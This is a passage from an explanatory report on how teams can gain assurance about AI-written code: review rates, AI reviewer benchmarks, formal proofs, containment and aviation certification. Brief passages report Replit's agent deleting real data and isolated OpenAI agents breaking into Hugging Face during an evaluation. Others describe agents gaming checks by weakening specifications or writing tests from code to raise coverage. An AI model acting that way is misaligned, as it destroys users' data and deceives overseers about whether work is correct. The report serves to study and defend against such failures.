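The study doesn't separate review from the other human steps, and a release may now contain more than it used to. But the number of new applications in several large online stores also rose, while use of new applications did not. Much of the extra code therefore seems to have brought users little benefit so far.

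### Who still gets reviewed

In open-source projects, the amount of review seems to depend more on who submits a change than on whether AI wrote it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and that share held steady over the study period. The typical review rate for AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

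The rate fell below 30% for the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators. But other people had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents may have made an existing habit worse.

He and colleagues found something similar inside their company. AI-written pull requests were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. Human review coverage fell for everyone's code as the total amount of code grew. A rule that only AI-written code needs extra review would therefore miss part of the problem.

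*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. Changes from people with little history on a project were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although new contributors may need the most attention.

### Do reviewers still understand the code?

Extra time helps little if a reviewer doesn't understand the system. In a trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior engineers completed tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz on the library. Those who used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster at the tasks.

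The trial tested people who had just written code, not reviewers, and didn't measure what they remembered months later. It is still relevant to code review because engineers who learn a system through an assistant may later have to review changes to it.

People can also overestimate how secure AI-assisted code is. In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, people who used an early OpenAI coding model generally wrote less secure code than those who worked without it, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. That model is long obsolete, but the overconfidence may persist. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites more recent research in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human code, despite evidence to the contrary.

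Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, describe vibe coding a tool for analysing software and putting off reading its code. When the tool's results didn't display correctly, they repeatedly asked the assistant for a fix. Each time, it added hundreds of lines, including new error handlers and debugging panels, but the problem remained. When they finally read the code, they found a simple mismatch between the part that sent the results and the part that displayed them. By then the repeated fixes had made the code harder to read.

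### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer is a model that receives a diff, often with access to the rest of the project, and returns a list of possible problems. For each problem, it typically gives the file and lines, the type, the severity and an explanation. The most important measures of its performance are the share of real flaws it finds and how often it flags code that is fine.

Measured detection rates for AI reviewers vary widely. In *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), eight leading models reviewed 350 pull requests and found only 15% to 31% of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The models did worse when given more of the surrounding code. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best systems found about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

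Yang, He and colleagues (2026) report much better results in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected bugs that people had confirmed and fixed, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and asked agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in one of its first five comments 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so 47.7% of the time.

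The results of these studies differ partly because some tested newer models, but probably more because they gave the models different tasks. Human reviewers comment on many things besides bugs, so matching their comments is a different task from finding a confirmed defect.

In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that were discovered only afterwards. The second figure is a good argument for using AI reviewers, because those bugs had got past whatever review the project did at the time. But the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody noticed, and it doesn't count how many of an agent's other comments are wrong.

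The agents did worse on large or mixed changes and on bugs that required knowledge of distant parts of the program. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from one large company, where more of the bugs required such knowledge. The agents also mostly read code without running it, and Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its turns.

Some agents relied on misleading comments or descriptions of the change. This is a particular concern when another agent wrote the description, because the description may repeat the misunderstanding behind the code. Sumner's approach in the Bun port reduces this risk by showing reviewing agents only the diff.

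#### Faulty changes that pass the tests

An unattended loop usually sends code for review only after the tests pass, so the reviewer mostly sees mistakes that the tests missed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this situation in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, using 90 changes that agents had written for Django, the website toolkit, and that had all passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. After running stricter tests and checking each change further, they judged 55 wrong and 35 correct.

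Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort. They could run the code and write their own tests. They accepted a wrong change in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and rejected a correct one in 27 of 315 (9%). More effort helped. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no model did better than that at any setting.

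Suppose a team has 1,000 changes that pass their tests, and 167 of them are wrong, the same share of Django changes that the stricter tests reject. Suppose also that the reviewer accepts 45% of wrong changes and rejects 9% of correct ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 833 correct changes | 758 | 75 |
| 167 wrong changes | 75 | 92 |

Review reduces the share of wrong changes from 16.7% to about 9% of those accepted. This is worthwhile, especially since the Opus reviews cost about nine cents each on average. But 75 wrong changes are still accepted, and more than four in ten rejections are mistaken. A coding loop that revises code after every rejection would therefore sometimes change code that was already correct.

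The definition of "wrong" is open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checks. Without those cases, the study no longer clearly shows that high effort catches more mistakes than low effort. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that uses AI review.

#### AI reviews as advice to people

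AI comments don't necessarily help human reviewers find more serious flaws. In a controlled study summarised by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor issues but no additional serious ones. They also didn't save time or become more confident. The AI comments drew their attention to particular places, so they may have given less attention to the rest of the code.

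A separate study of 4,335 industry pull requests found that developers acted on many automated comments but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones. Pull requests also took longer to close on average.

### When two reviewers miss the same flaws

Since AI reviews are cheap, a team might try to make up for one reviewer's misses by adding another. How much this helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *p* of flaws, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The share that both miss is:

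```
both_miss = p^2 + ρ * p * (1 - p)
```

The first term is what would happen if the misses were independent. The second is the extra overlap from the correlation. If each reviewer misses 20%, the results are:

| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both miss | Out of 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, three times as many flaws get past both as would if their misses were independent. When one reviewer misses a flaw, the other has a 60% chance of missing it too. At a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches no flaws that the first missed.

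Two copies of the same model are likely to miss many of the same flaws because they learned from the same data. Different models can too, since much of their training data overlaps and they may read the same misleading comment or incomplete specification. Some flaws are hard for both people and models to find.

This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that using several reviewing agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost, while a prompt that encouraged one agent to explore the code more widely improved it by 5.8% at 1.10 times the cost.

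Models can find many flaws in their own code. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of code that they had written and that the study had mathematically proved to be vulnerable, and they identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. This is more encouraging than the replay experiment by Deng and colleagues, where asking an agent to review its changes hardly helped. But every piece of code in the *Broken by Default* test was vulnerable, so a model that labelled all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. The study also didn't compare models reviewing their own code with models reviewing each other's, so it can't show whether reviewing one's own code is a handicap.

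An AI reviewer from a different company may still miss bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested several AI reviewers, including a panel of four models from three families, on five Python functions with one planted bug each. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and how much the code revealed about the rule it was supposed to follow.

Five functions are too few for a reliable rate, but the explanation makes sense. Suppose the clinic's code refuses cancellations within 48 hours when the limit should be 24. The code looks reasonable, and no model can detect the error without access to the rule. Giving one reviewer the specification would help more than adding three reviewers without it.

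A team can estimate how much two reviewers' mistakes overlap by having both review the same set of known flaws. If each misses 40 of 200 flaws and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about eight of the same flaws. If they miss 24 of the same flaws, the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. The same check works for a person and a model. The person should probably read the change before seeing the model's comments, to keep their mistakes as independent as possible.

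### Ways to ration human attention

If people can't read all the code, a team has to decide what they will read. He et al. recommend settling in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. Otherwise, whoever is busiest that day decides.

| Basis for choosing | What a person reads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Changes that could do the most harm | Someone has to recognise the risk before reading |
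| Component | Every change to critical parts, such as login and permissions | Code elsewhere can bypass those parts |
| Random sample | A fixed share of all changes | Most individual flaws fall outside the sample |
| Specification and tests | The rules and checks, but not the code | The code may do things that neither one mentions |

Faros recommends choosing reviewers by risk, with people reviewing security-sensitive and customer-facing code and AI reviewing the rest. Yang and colleagues suggest putting more effort into reviewing complex changes, where AI reviewers are weakest. But a dangerous change can look routine. At the clinic, the change that stopped free appointments from going to the waiting list was described as "remove duplicate code". The agent that wrote a change shouldn't rate its risk, and the rules for choosing a reviewer should be based on which files and functions the change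 touches, not only its size or title.

Choosing by component is easier to enforce. If every request for patient data has to pass through one small module, an engineer can read each change to that module closely, and an automatic check can look for pages that get the data another way. This works only if someone designed the system with such a boundary, which is one reason to decide on the structure before agents start writing code.

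Random sampling is a poor way to catch a particular flaw. If reviewers read 10% of changes and notice 80% of the flaws in them, they catch 8% of all flaws. Sampling is better for checking whether the other methods work. If engineers read 60 randomly chosen changes from the "low-risk" group and find no serious flaws, then by the 3/*n* rule, serious flaws probably affect no more than about 5% of that group, provided the engineers would have noticed them. If they found even one, the team would have reason to reconsider how it classifies risk.

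Reading the specification and tests takes much less time than reading the code. An engineer could check the clinic's cancellation rule and its three tests in a few minutes, and would probably notice that one of the tests contradicts the rule. But the tests wouldn't reveal an extra route that lets a visitor cancel someone else's appointment.

These methods work best together. A reviewer with six hours and 20 changes could spend an hour on each of the four riskiest, half an hour on each of two chosen at random, and the last hour on new specifications and tests. The other 14 changes would rely on automated tests and AI review. If the reviewer split the six hours equally, each change would get 18 minutes.

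### Should a person still read every change?

One argument for reviewing every change is that nobody can be sure a change is harmless until they have read it, so any rule for choosing which changes to read could skip a harmful one. AI reviewers still miss many of the mistakes that tests miss. Reading every change also keeps at least one person familiar with the whole system, so someone can repair it when an agent can't.

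Full review limits output to what people can read, but the loss may be smaller than it seems. If a 180% increase in commits leads to only 30% more releases, a team might produce much less code and lose little useful software. It could also ask agents for smaller changes, or have them spend more time testing each one.

The opposing case is that full review had often become a formality before agents arrived. At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without a written comment, both before and after the surge. Those approvals don't show whether anyone read the code, since a good change may need no comment. Requiring more approvals, as Amazon reportedly did with senior sign-off, doesn't by itself give anyone more time to read.

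Full review still makes sense for code that controls access to patient records, even if that means producing less of it. For a page that displays the clinic's opening hours, tests and an AI review are probably enough. In both cases, the pull request should record what the reviewer did. Otherwise, the next engineer can't tell whether the reviewer spent an hour reading the code or two seconds approving it, and has little basis for deciding how far to trust it.

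## What can proofs and containment guarantee about unread code?

A formal proof can guarantee that a program meets its specification for every input, including inputs nobody thought to test. Containment limits the harm a program can do, whether or not it is correct. Neither requires anyone to read the code, but a proof depends on somebody getting the specification right, and containment depends on the barriers holding.

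### How a proof replaces reading

Formal verification has four parts. The specification states in a precise language what the program must do. The program is ordinary code. The proof is a series of logical steps showing that the program meets the specification. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows, so a model can write both the program and the proof, and nobody has to read either.

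Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate this with a loop that adds up the whole numbers to *n*. A simplified version looks like this:

```
total = 0
k = 0
while k < n:
    k = k + 1
    total = total + k
```

The specification requires `total` to end up equal to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 whenever *n* is zero or more. Tests could confirm this for the first thousand values of *n* but not for the rest. A proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that `total` equals *k*(*k* + 1)/2. At the start, both sides are zero. Each pass adds *k* + 1 to the total, which gives (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2, the same formula with *k* + 1 in place of *k*. The loop stops when *k* reaches *n*, so the total is then *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

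In the programming language Dafny, the author supplies invariants like this one and an automatic solver works out the remaining steps. Verus works similarly for Rust. Lean, which mathematicians also use, relies on a small proof checker called a kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code, so people can audit all of it. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself, and a team can run the same proof through several of them in case one has a bug.

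### Specifying a sort

Suppose the imaginary clinic wants a function that sorts a list of numbers. In Dafny, the specification might begin like this:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
    ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
```

The `ensures` line requires that no number in the output is larger than one that comes after it. That sounds like a definition of sorting, but this program also satisfies it:

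```
{
    output := [];
}
```

An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the checker would be right to accept the proof. The specification also has to require the same elements as the input:

```
    ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset ignores order but counts repeats. If it didn't count them, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still meet the specification. With both `ensures` lines, every list of numbers has exactly one correct output. Someone who understands those two lines can trust the result without knowing which sorting method the program uses.

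Most specifications allow more unexpected behavior. For example, a clinic's website that shows no appointments at all satisfies the rule that no patient can see another patient's appointments, so the clinic also has to require that patients can see their own.

The reader has to check the definitions behind a specification too. If an agent can redefine "sorted" so that every list counts as sorted, a proof that the output is sorted is worthless. Breen and colleagues therefore reject any change to the original requirements, along with commands that make Dafny assume a fact without proof. A separate model then looks for tricks that these automatic checks miss.

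### Kleppmann's argument

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that AI will make this kind of verification common. He explains that cost has always been the obstacle. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work for each line of C. For most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would, and users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway.

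Language models are getting good at writing proofs, and Kleppmann considers this one of the best uses for them, because a proof checker will reject a plausible but wrong proof. He also thinks AI increases the need for proofs, since people would otherwise have to review all the code it writes. He looks forward to stating what a program should do and letting a model "vibe code the implementation along with a proof that it satisfies the specification". Developers would then have as little reason to read the code as they now have to read a compiler's output. He accepts that they would still need expertise to write and read specifications.

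### How often models succeed

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested the part of this plan that comes after the specification. They use "vericoding" to mean generating a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, many translated from existing sets of programming tasks.

| Language | Specifications | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
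|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The success rates cover only specifications that passed quality checks, and the Lean rates also exclude about 4,000 specifications with weaker requirements. The best-known results, 82%, 44% and 27%, are in the last column, so a team using one model should have expected a lower success rate. Each model usually had five attempts at a task, and few tasks needed more than 100 lines of code.

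Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had proved something other than what the task's designer intended.

Newer systems do far better on tasks of this size. On Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks within the 2025 benchmark, the best model solved 15.3%. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary coding agents now solve all 189. On AlgoVeri, a set of 77 tasks, ordinary agents solved 69 to 71 and the paper's own system solved 76. When an attempted proof reveals an input for which the code fails, that system repairs the code without changing the specification. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because agents can now use Lean as they work instead of submitting five attempts.

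Models still fail on many harder problems. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single attempt. Their system, which feeds the checker's error messages back to the model, solved 56.4% overall and 28% of the hardest 50.

The researchers then ran the proved programs on the competition's original tests. Of 127 proved solutions to the easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Translating Dafny into Python for the tests caused some of the slowness. But the specifications set no limit on time or memory, so a slow program with an easy proof could satisfy them.

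### When the specification is wrong

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the specification. A clinic owner who starts with a request in plain English needs someone to write one.

In *SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote the specification as well as the code and proof. The results passed Dafny's checks on 91.6% of 178 tasks, but this shows only that the code matched the model's own interpretation of the request. When a proof fails, the system can also add conditions to the specification, such as requiring that an input isn't negative. Such a condition may be a sensible clarification or may exclude a case the user cares about. The researchers could compare the results with reference programs, which a clinic owner wouldn't have.

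The best evidence on realistic work comes from *SWE-Proof* by Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), who wrote formal specifications for all 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and used them to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of the model's fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input.

One report was about charts that cut off part of the data. The specification for the fix requires the chart's boundary to contain every point and each side of the boundary to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a fix that drew an enormous, mostly empty chart would satisfy the specification. That weaker specification would have the same kind of gap as in the sorting example.

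Opus 4.8 resolved 95.1% of the reports when given a correct specification and 85.0% without one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed the researchers' audit, and most of the others covered only part of the required behaviour. The 95.1% is a best case, because the system that produced the correct specifications had seen the official fixes, which would not be available in ordinary work.

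Ma and colleagues also report that the audit rejected 51% of the specifications for resolved bug reports and 92% for unresolved ones. Both rates are too high to fit an overall pass rate of 56%, so the figures presumably cover different samples. They still suggest that better specifications go with better fixes.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof also depends on assumptions about everything around the program. The projects in SWE-Proof are in Python, but two of its three verification tools check a version of the fix written in another language. The researchers ran at least 100,000 inputs through both versions to check that they matched. They also had to assume facts about existing functions that the fix relies on, and they tested those assumptions by looking for cases where they failed. Part of the assurance still comes from testing.

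The lean-zip project shows what a proof can leave unchecked. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any input under about a gigabyte. This would also be true of a program that did no compression and returned the data unchanged. Other evidence has to rule that out, such as the original library's tests, which the Lean version passed.

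In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip with more than 105 million automatically generated inputs. The attempt found no memory flaws in the Lean code, although this kind of software has a long history of them. But a 156-byte file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The attempt also found a memory flaw in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

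The checking process can have gaps too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled version gave a different answer from its mathematical definition. The security company used the contradiction to produce a tiny, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean displayed as checked. The kernel was sound, but the proof used `native_decide`, which tells Lean to trust the result of running compiled code. Lean can list the assumptions behind any proof, and the list for this proof included its reliance on compiled code. A team that accepts proofs from agents should check that list automatically and reject any proof with unexpected assumptions.

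### Cost, and requirements that resist formal statement

Proofs have become easier to produce, but they still take work. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that lean-zip took about 660 Claude Code sessions and 653 merged changes over two months. Compression is also a favourable case because a public standard defines the format, whereas few businesses have such an exact specification for their booking rules.

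Proofs also need maintenance. De Moura warns that proofs relying on automatic solvers often break when the solver changes or somebody rewords a specification without changing its meaning. To make specifications easier to write, he suggests using a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one. An agent can then write the fast version and prove that it gives the same answers. This resembles testing a port against the original program, except that the proof covers every input.

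Some requirements can be stated formally but are easy to overlook. De Moura's example is encryption code whose running time reveals part of a secret key. A proof can rule this out, but only if someone thought to include the requirement in the specification. Other requirements have no obvious formal version, such as the requirement that an anxious patient understand a reminder. Still others depend on a decision about values. A specification for a voting system or medical device can record that decision for others to inspect, but somebody still has to make it.

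### Limiting the damage

Containment restricts what a program can reach, in case it is wrong. Under the rule of least privilege, each program gets only the permissions it needs. The clinic's reminder service only needs to read names, phone numbers and appointment times, so it shouldn't be able to read medical notes or delete anything. Isolation enforces such limits by running the program in a container or on a separate machine with restricted access to files and networks.

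Coding agents need the same treatment. An agent that works on a test copy of the database, without the password for the real one, can't delete the real data the way Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's.

However, isolation can fail. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. The software and settings that enforce isolation deserve closer reading than the code they isolate. They are also good candidates for proof, because they are fairly small and protect many programs at once. According to De Moura, Amazon's cloud division has used Lean to verify Cedar, which decides whether users have permission to do something.

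#### Release gates

*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a release gate, an automatic check that blocks software from being released if it breaks a rule. Xie designed it after the Claude Code leak, in which the package included a source map, a debugging file that can contain a program's original code. The build had correctly produced this file, so checking the code before the build wouldn't have caught the mistake. VibeGuard runs after the build and before publication.

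It looks for source maps, faulty packaging rules, passwords and keys written into the code, risky dependencies, and stray files such as private settings. The default policy blocks a release with any critical or high-severity finding, or more than five medium-severity findings. It also blocks any source map that contains the original code, whatever else the scan finds. Xie argues that models are good at adding what users ask for but seldom check that something is absent, as safe packaging requires.

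Xie tested VibeGuard on eight small projects, seven with planted problems and one without. It made 17 correct detections, missed nothing and raised two false alarms. It blocked the seven faulty projects and passed the clean one. This shows the tool works as designed, but real projects will have problems that its designer didn't plant. Even if the 17 problems it detected had been a random sample of real ones, the result would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 16%. VibeGuard also covers only JavaScript and Python packages, and it can't find faults that appear only when a program runs.

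#### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a new version goes to a small share of users first. Suppose the clinic's site takes 500 bookings a day and sends 5% of them, or 25, through the new version. A fault that affects one booking in ten has a 93% chance of appearing on the first day, when it can affect at most 25 bookings. A fault that affects one booking in a thousand has only a 2.5% chance of appearing that day, so it will probably reach everyone if the clinic expands the rollout quickly.

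This works only for faults that someone notices, and a page that shows patients each other's records may produce no error message. Rollback can stop a leak, but it can't recover the leaked records or return money that the new version has taken.

### Which method supports which claim

The table compares these methods with testing and static analysis.

| Claim | Proof | Testing | Static analysis | Containment |
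|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output is right for every valid input | Strong support, if the specification is right | Only for the inputs tried, or as a failure rate | Little | None |
| The code has no known kind of security flaw | Strong for flaws that the specification rules out | Some | Good for familiar patterns, with misses and false alarms | None, but it limits what an attacker can reach |
| Every necessary protection is still there | Strong, if the specification requires it | Good, if a test covers it | Weak | None |
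| A fault can't reach patient records | Strong, if the proof covers the barrier | Some, from attempts to get through | Some, by finding excess permissions | Strong, if the barrier holds |
| The program is fast enough | Usually none | Good | Little | None, but a time limit stops a runaway program |
| The program is what people need | None | Some, if those people try it | None | None |

### An assurance case for two unread components

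Suppose agents have written two components for the clinic, and nobody has read either. One shrinks the profile photos that patients upload, and the other takes payments. The case for the image resizer can rest almost entirely on containment:

- **Claim:** A fault in the resizer can't expose patient records or damage the rest of the site.
- **Argument:** The resizer can read one photo and write one new file. It has no network access and no database password. The site starts a fresh copy for each photo, so one patient's picture can't end up in another's file. Limits on time and memory stop it if it runs out of control.
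- **Evidence:** An engineer has read the isolation settings. An automatic test puts a hostile program in the resizer's place and confirms that it can't open a connection, read other files or exceed its limits. A separate program checks that each new file is an ordinary image before the site displays it.

The test of the barrier doesn't depend on the resizer's code, so an agent can rewrite the resizer every night without invalidating the evidence. The photos may still come out blurred or sideways, which is tolerable for a profile picture. A photo that a doctor will use to assess a rash would also need evidence that the resizer is correct.

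The payment service has to reach the outside world and move money, so the clinic can't isolate it in the same way:

- **Claim:** The service charges for each completed appointment exactly once, at the agreed price.
- **Argument:** A small core decides when to charge and how much. It gives every charge a reference number that depends only on the appointment, and the payment company ignores a repeated request with the same number.
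- **Evidence:** A machine-checked proof shows that the core requests the right amount and never uses two reference numbers for one appointment. An engineer has read the specification and the list of assumptions. A test sends the payment company the same request twice and confirms that it makes only one charge. Each day, a separate program compares the company's records with the clinic's appointments.

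The reference number matters because a connection can fail just after the service requests a payment. The service then has no confirmation of whether the charge went through, so it has to try again. A proof about the clinic's code can't establish what the payment company will do with the second request, so that part of the argument needs a test. The daily comparison also checks for missing charges, because a service that never charged anyone would pass a check for double charges.

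Containment can still limit the damage if the service's credentials permit charges but not transfers to other accounts, and the clinic sets a daily limit. If the service normally takes £5,000 a day from 100 patients, a limit of £6,000 would stop a runaway fault but would still let the service overcharge every patient by £10. The proof and the daily comparison have to deal with errors of that size. If the clinic can't get a proof, an engineer should read the core closely, or the clinic should use the payment company's own checkout page.

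## Could unread code be certified for aircraft, cars and medical devices?

Certified aircraft already contain some code that no person has read, but it comes from specially qualified code generators, and language models don't yet meet that standard. Leaving a language model's code unread is realistic only where a failure would do little harm. Where a failure could injure people, safety standards require checking the code against its requirements, whoever or whatever wrote it.

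These standards require more evidence the more harm a failure could do. In civil aviation, the main one is DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to show that airborne software is fit to fly. A manufacturer may propose another way but must persuade the regulator that it is as good.

### How DO-178C sets the amount of evidence

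Engineers first work out the worst effect a failure could have, and this determines the software's level. Each level has objectives the team must meet, such as showing that the code satisfies its requirements. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
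| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew struggling to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | Much more work for the crew, perhaps minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a change of route | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

DO-178C relies on evidence about how people specified, built and checked the software, because nobody can run enough tests to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Its levels therefore don't correspond to measured failure rates.

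Level C includes objectives for checking the source code but Level D does not, so a team building Level D software could leave the code unread without missing an objective. The team would still have to write requirements and test the program against them.

If Level D software shares a computer with Level A software, the team also has to show that a fault in one can't disturb the other. The barrier between them needs Level A evidence. The clinic's case for its image resizer uses the same reasoning.

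### From requirement to code to test

DO-178C requires traceability, a record that links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Suppose an airliner uses software to control its thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Deploying one in flight could cause a crash, so this software is Level A.

| Step | Content |
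|---|---|
| High-level requirement | The reversers deploy only when the pilot commands it and the aircraft is on the ground |
| Low-level requirement | Deploy if the lever is pulled and the wheels either carry weight or are spinning |
| Code | `deploy = lever_pulled and (weight_on_wheels or wheels_spinning)` |
| Tests | Set the three inputs and compare the result with the requirement |

Traceability links requirements to code in both directions, so a check can find requirements that haven't been implemented and code that needs explaining because no requirement calls for it. At the imaginary clinic, this check would have shown that the waiting-list function had no requirement, and somebody would have had to write the rule down.

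However, a model can also produce the links backwards, by deriving the requirements from the code. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists useful jobs for AI, including working out what existing code is for and writing its requirements. That may be a sensible way to document old code, but if an agent misunderstands a request, writes the code and then derives the requirements from it, the requirements will describe the misunderstanding even though every link is complete. For new software, the requirements have to come first, from people who know what the aircraft should do.

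### Checking the source code

At Levels A to C, the team must show that the source code meets its low-level requirements, fits the planned architecture, follows the project's coding standard, traces to the requirements, and is accurate and consistent. The check for accuracy and consistency covers faults such as a number too large for its reserved space. At Levels A and B, the team must also show that the code can be verified.

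DO-178C doesn't strictly require anyone to read every line of code, because it allows either a review, in which a person judges the code, or an analysis, which gives repeatable evidence. Static analysis works well for checking code against a coding standard. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) examines how well models' code complies with MISRA C++, a set of rules for using C++ in critical systems. Full compliance would support the objective on coding standards, but not the harder objective that the code does what its requirements state. Showing that takes either someone who understands both the code and the requirements or a formal proof. The DO-333 supplement explains how to use proofs as evidence.

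Independence is also harder to judge when an agent writes the code. An engineer who writes the prompt and then reviews the code didn't write it, but she may have put her own misunderstanding into the prompt. A cautious team would treat her as the author and have someone else review the code. A second agent running on the same model would be only partly independent. The team should record which requirements, code and tests came from a model, since otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a check was independent.

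### What structural coverage establishes

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Level C requires statement coverage, in which every statement runs at least once. Level B adds decision coverage, in which every decision comes out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

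The thrust-reverser rule has the form "A and (B or C)", where A is the lever, B is weight on the wheels and C is spinning wheels. Three conditions that can each be true or false give eight combinations. Four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on wheels | C: wheels spinning | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | True | False | True | Yes |
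| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | False | True | False | No |

Changing only A between tests 1 and 4 changes the result. So does changing only B between tests 1 and 3, or only C between tests 2 and 3.

In general, *n* conditions need at least *n* + 1 tests, as LDRA, which sells testing tools, explains, whereas testing every combination takes 2^*n*. With six conditions, that is 7 tests instead of 64. LDRA considers testing every combination practical for up to three conditions, and the thrust-reverser example shows why a team should. Suppose an agent had written this instead:

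```
deploy = lever_pulled and (weight_on_wheels != wheels_spinning)
```

The symbol `!=` means "is different from", so the reversers now deploy only if exactly one of the two wheel conditions is true. This code passes all four tests. The same pairs of tests also show that each condition affects the result, so MC/DC is complete. But in a normal landing, the wheels both carry weight and spin, so the reversers would stay shut.

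Any sensible set of tests based on the requirements would include a normal landing, but the coverage figure wouldn't show if that test were missing. It also wouldn't show that the agent had failed to implement a requirement, because there would be no code to measure.

Coverage is better at finding the opposite problem, code that nobody asked for. If the tests come from the requirements and part of the program never runs, the team has to explain why that part is there. This is a valuable check on code that an agent wrote, but it stops working if the agent raises coverage by writing tests from the code, because those tests will run the unrequested part too.

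That shortcut will be tempting. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a survey in which many aviation developers considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. A coding loop could probably do the work much more cheaply, since it can use the missing coverage as a clear guide. An auditor would then need to check where the tests' expected results came from as well as the coverage percentage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), gives regulators a five-step way to assess coverage claims without relying on a coverage tool.

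### Could a language model be a qualified tool?

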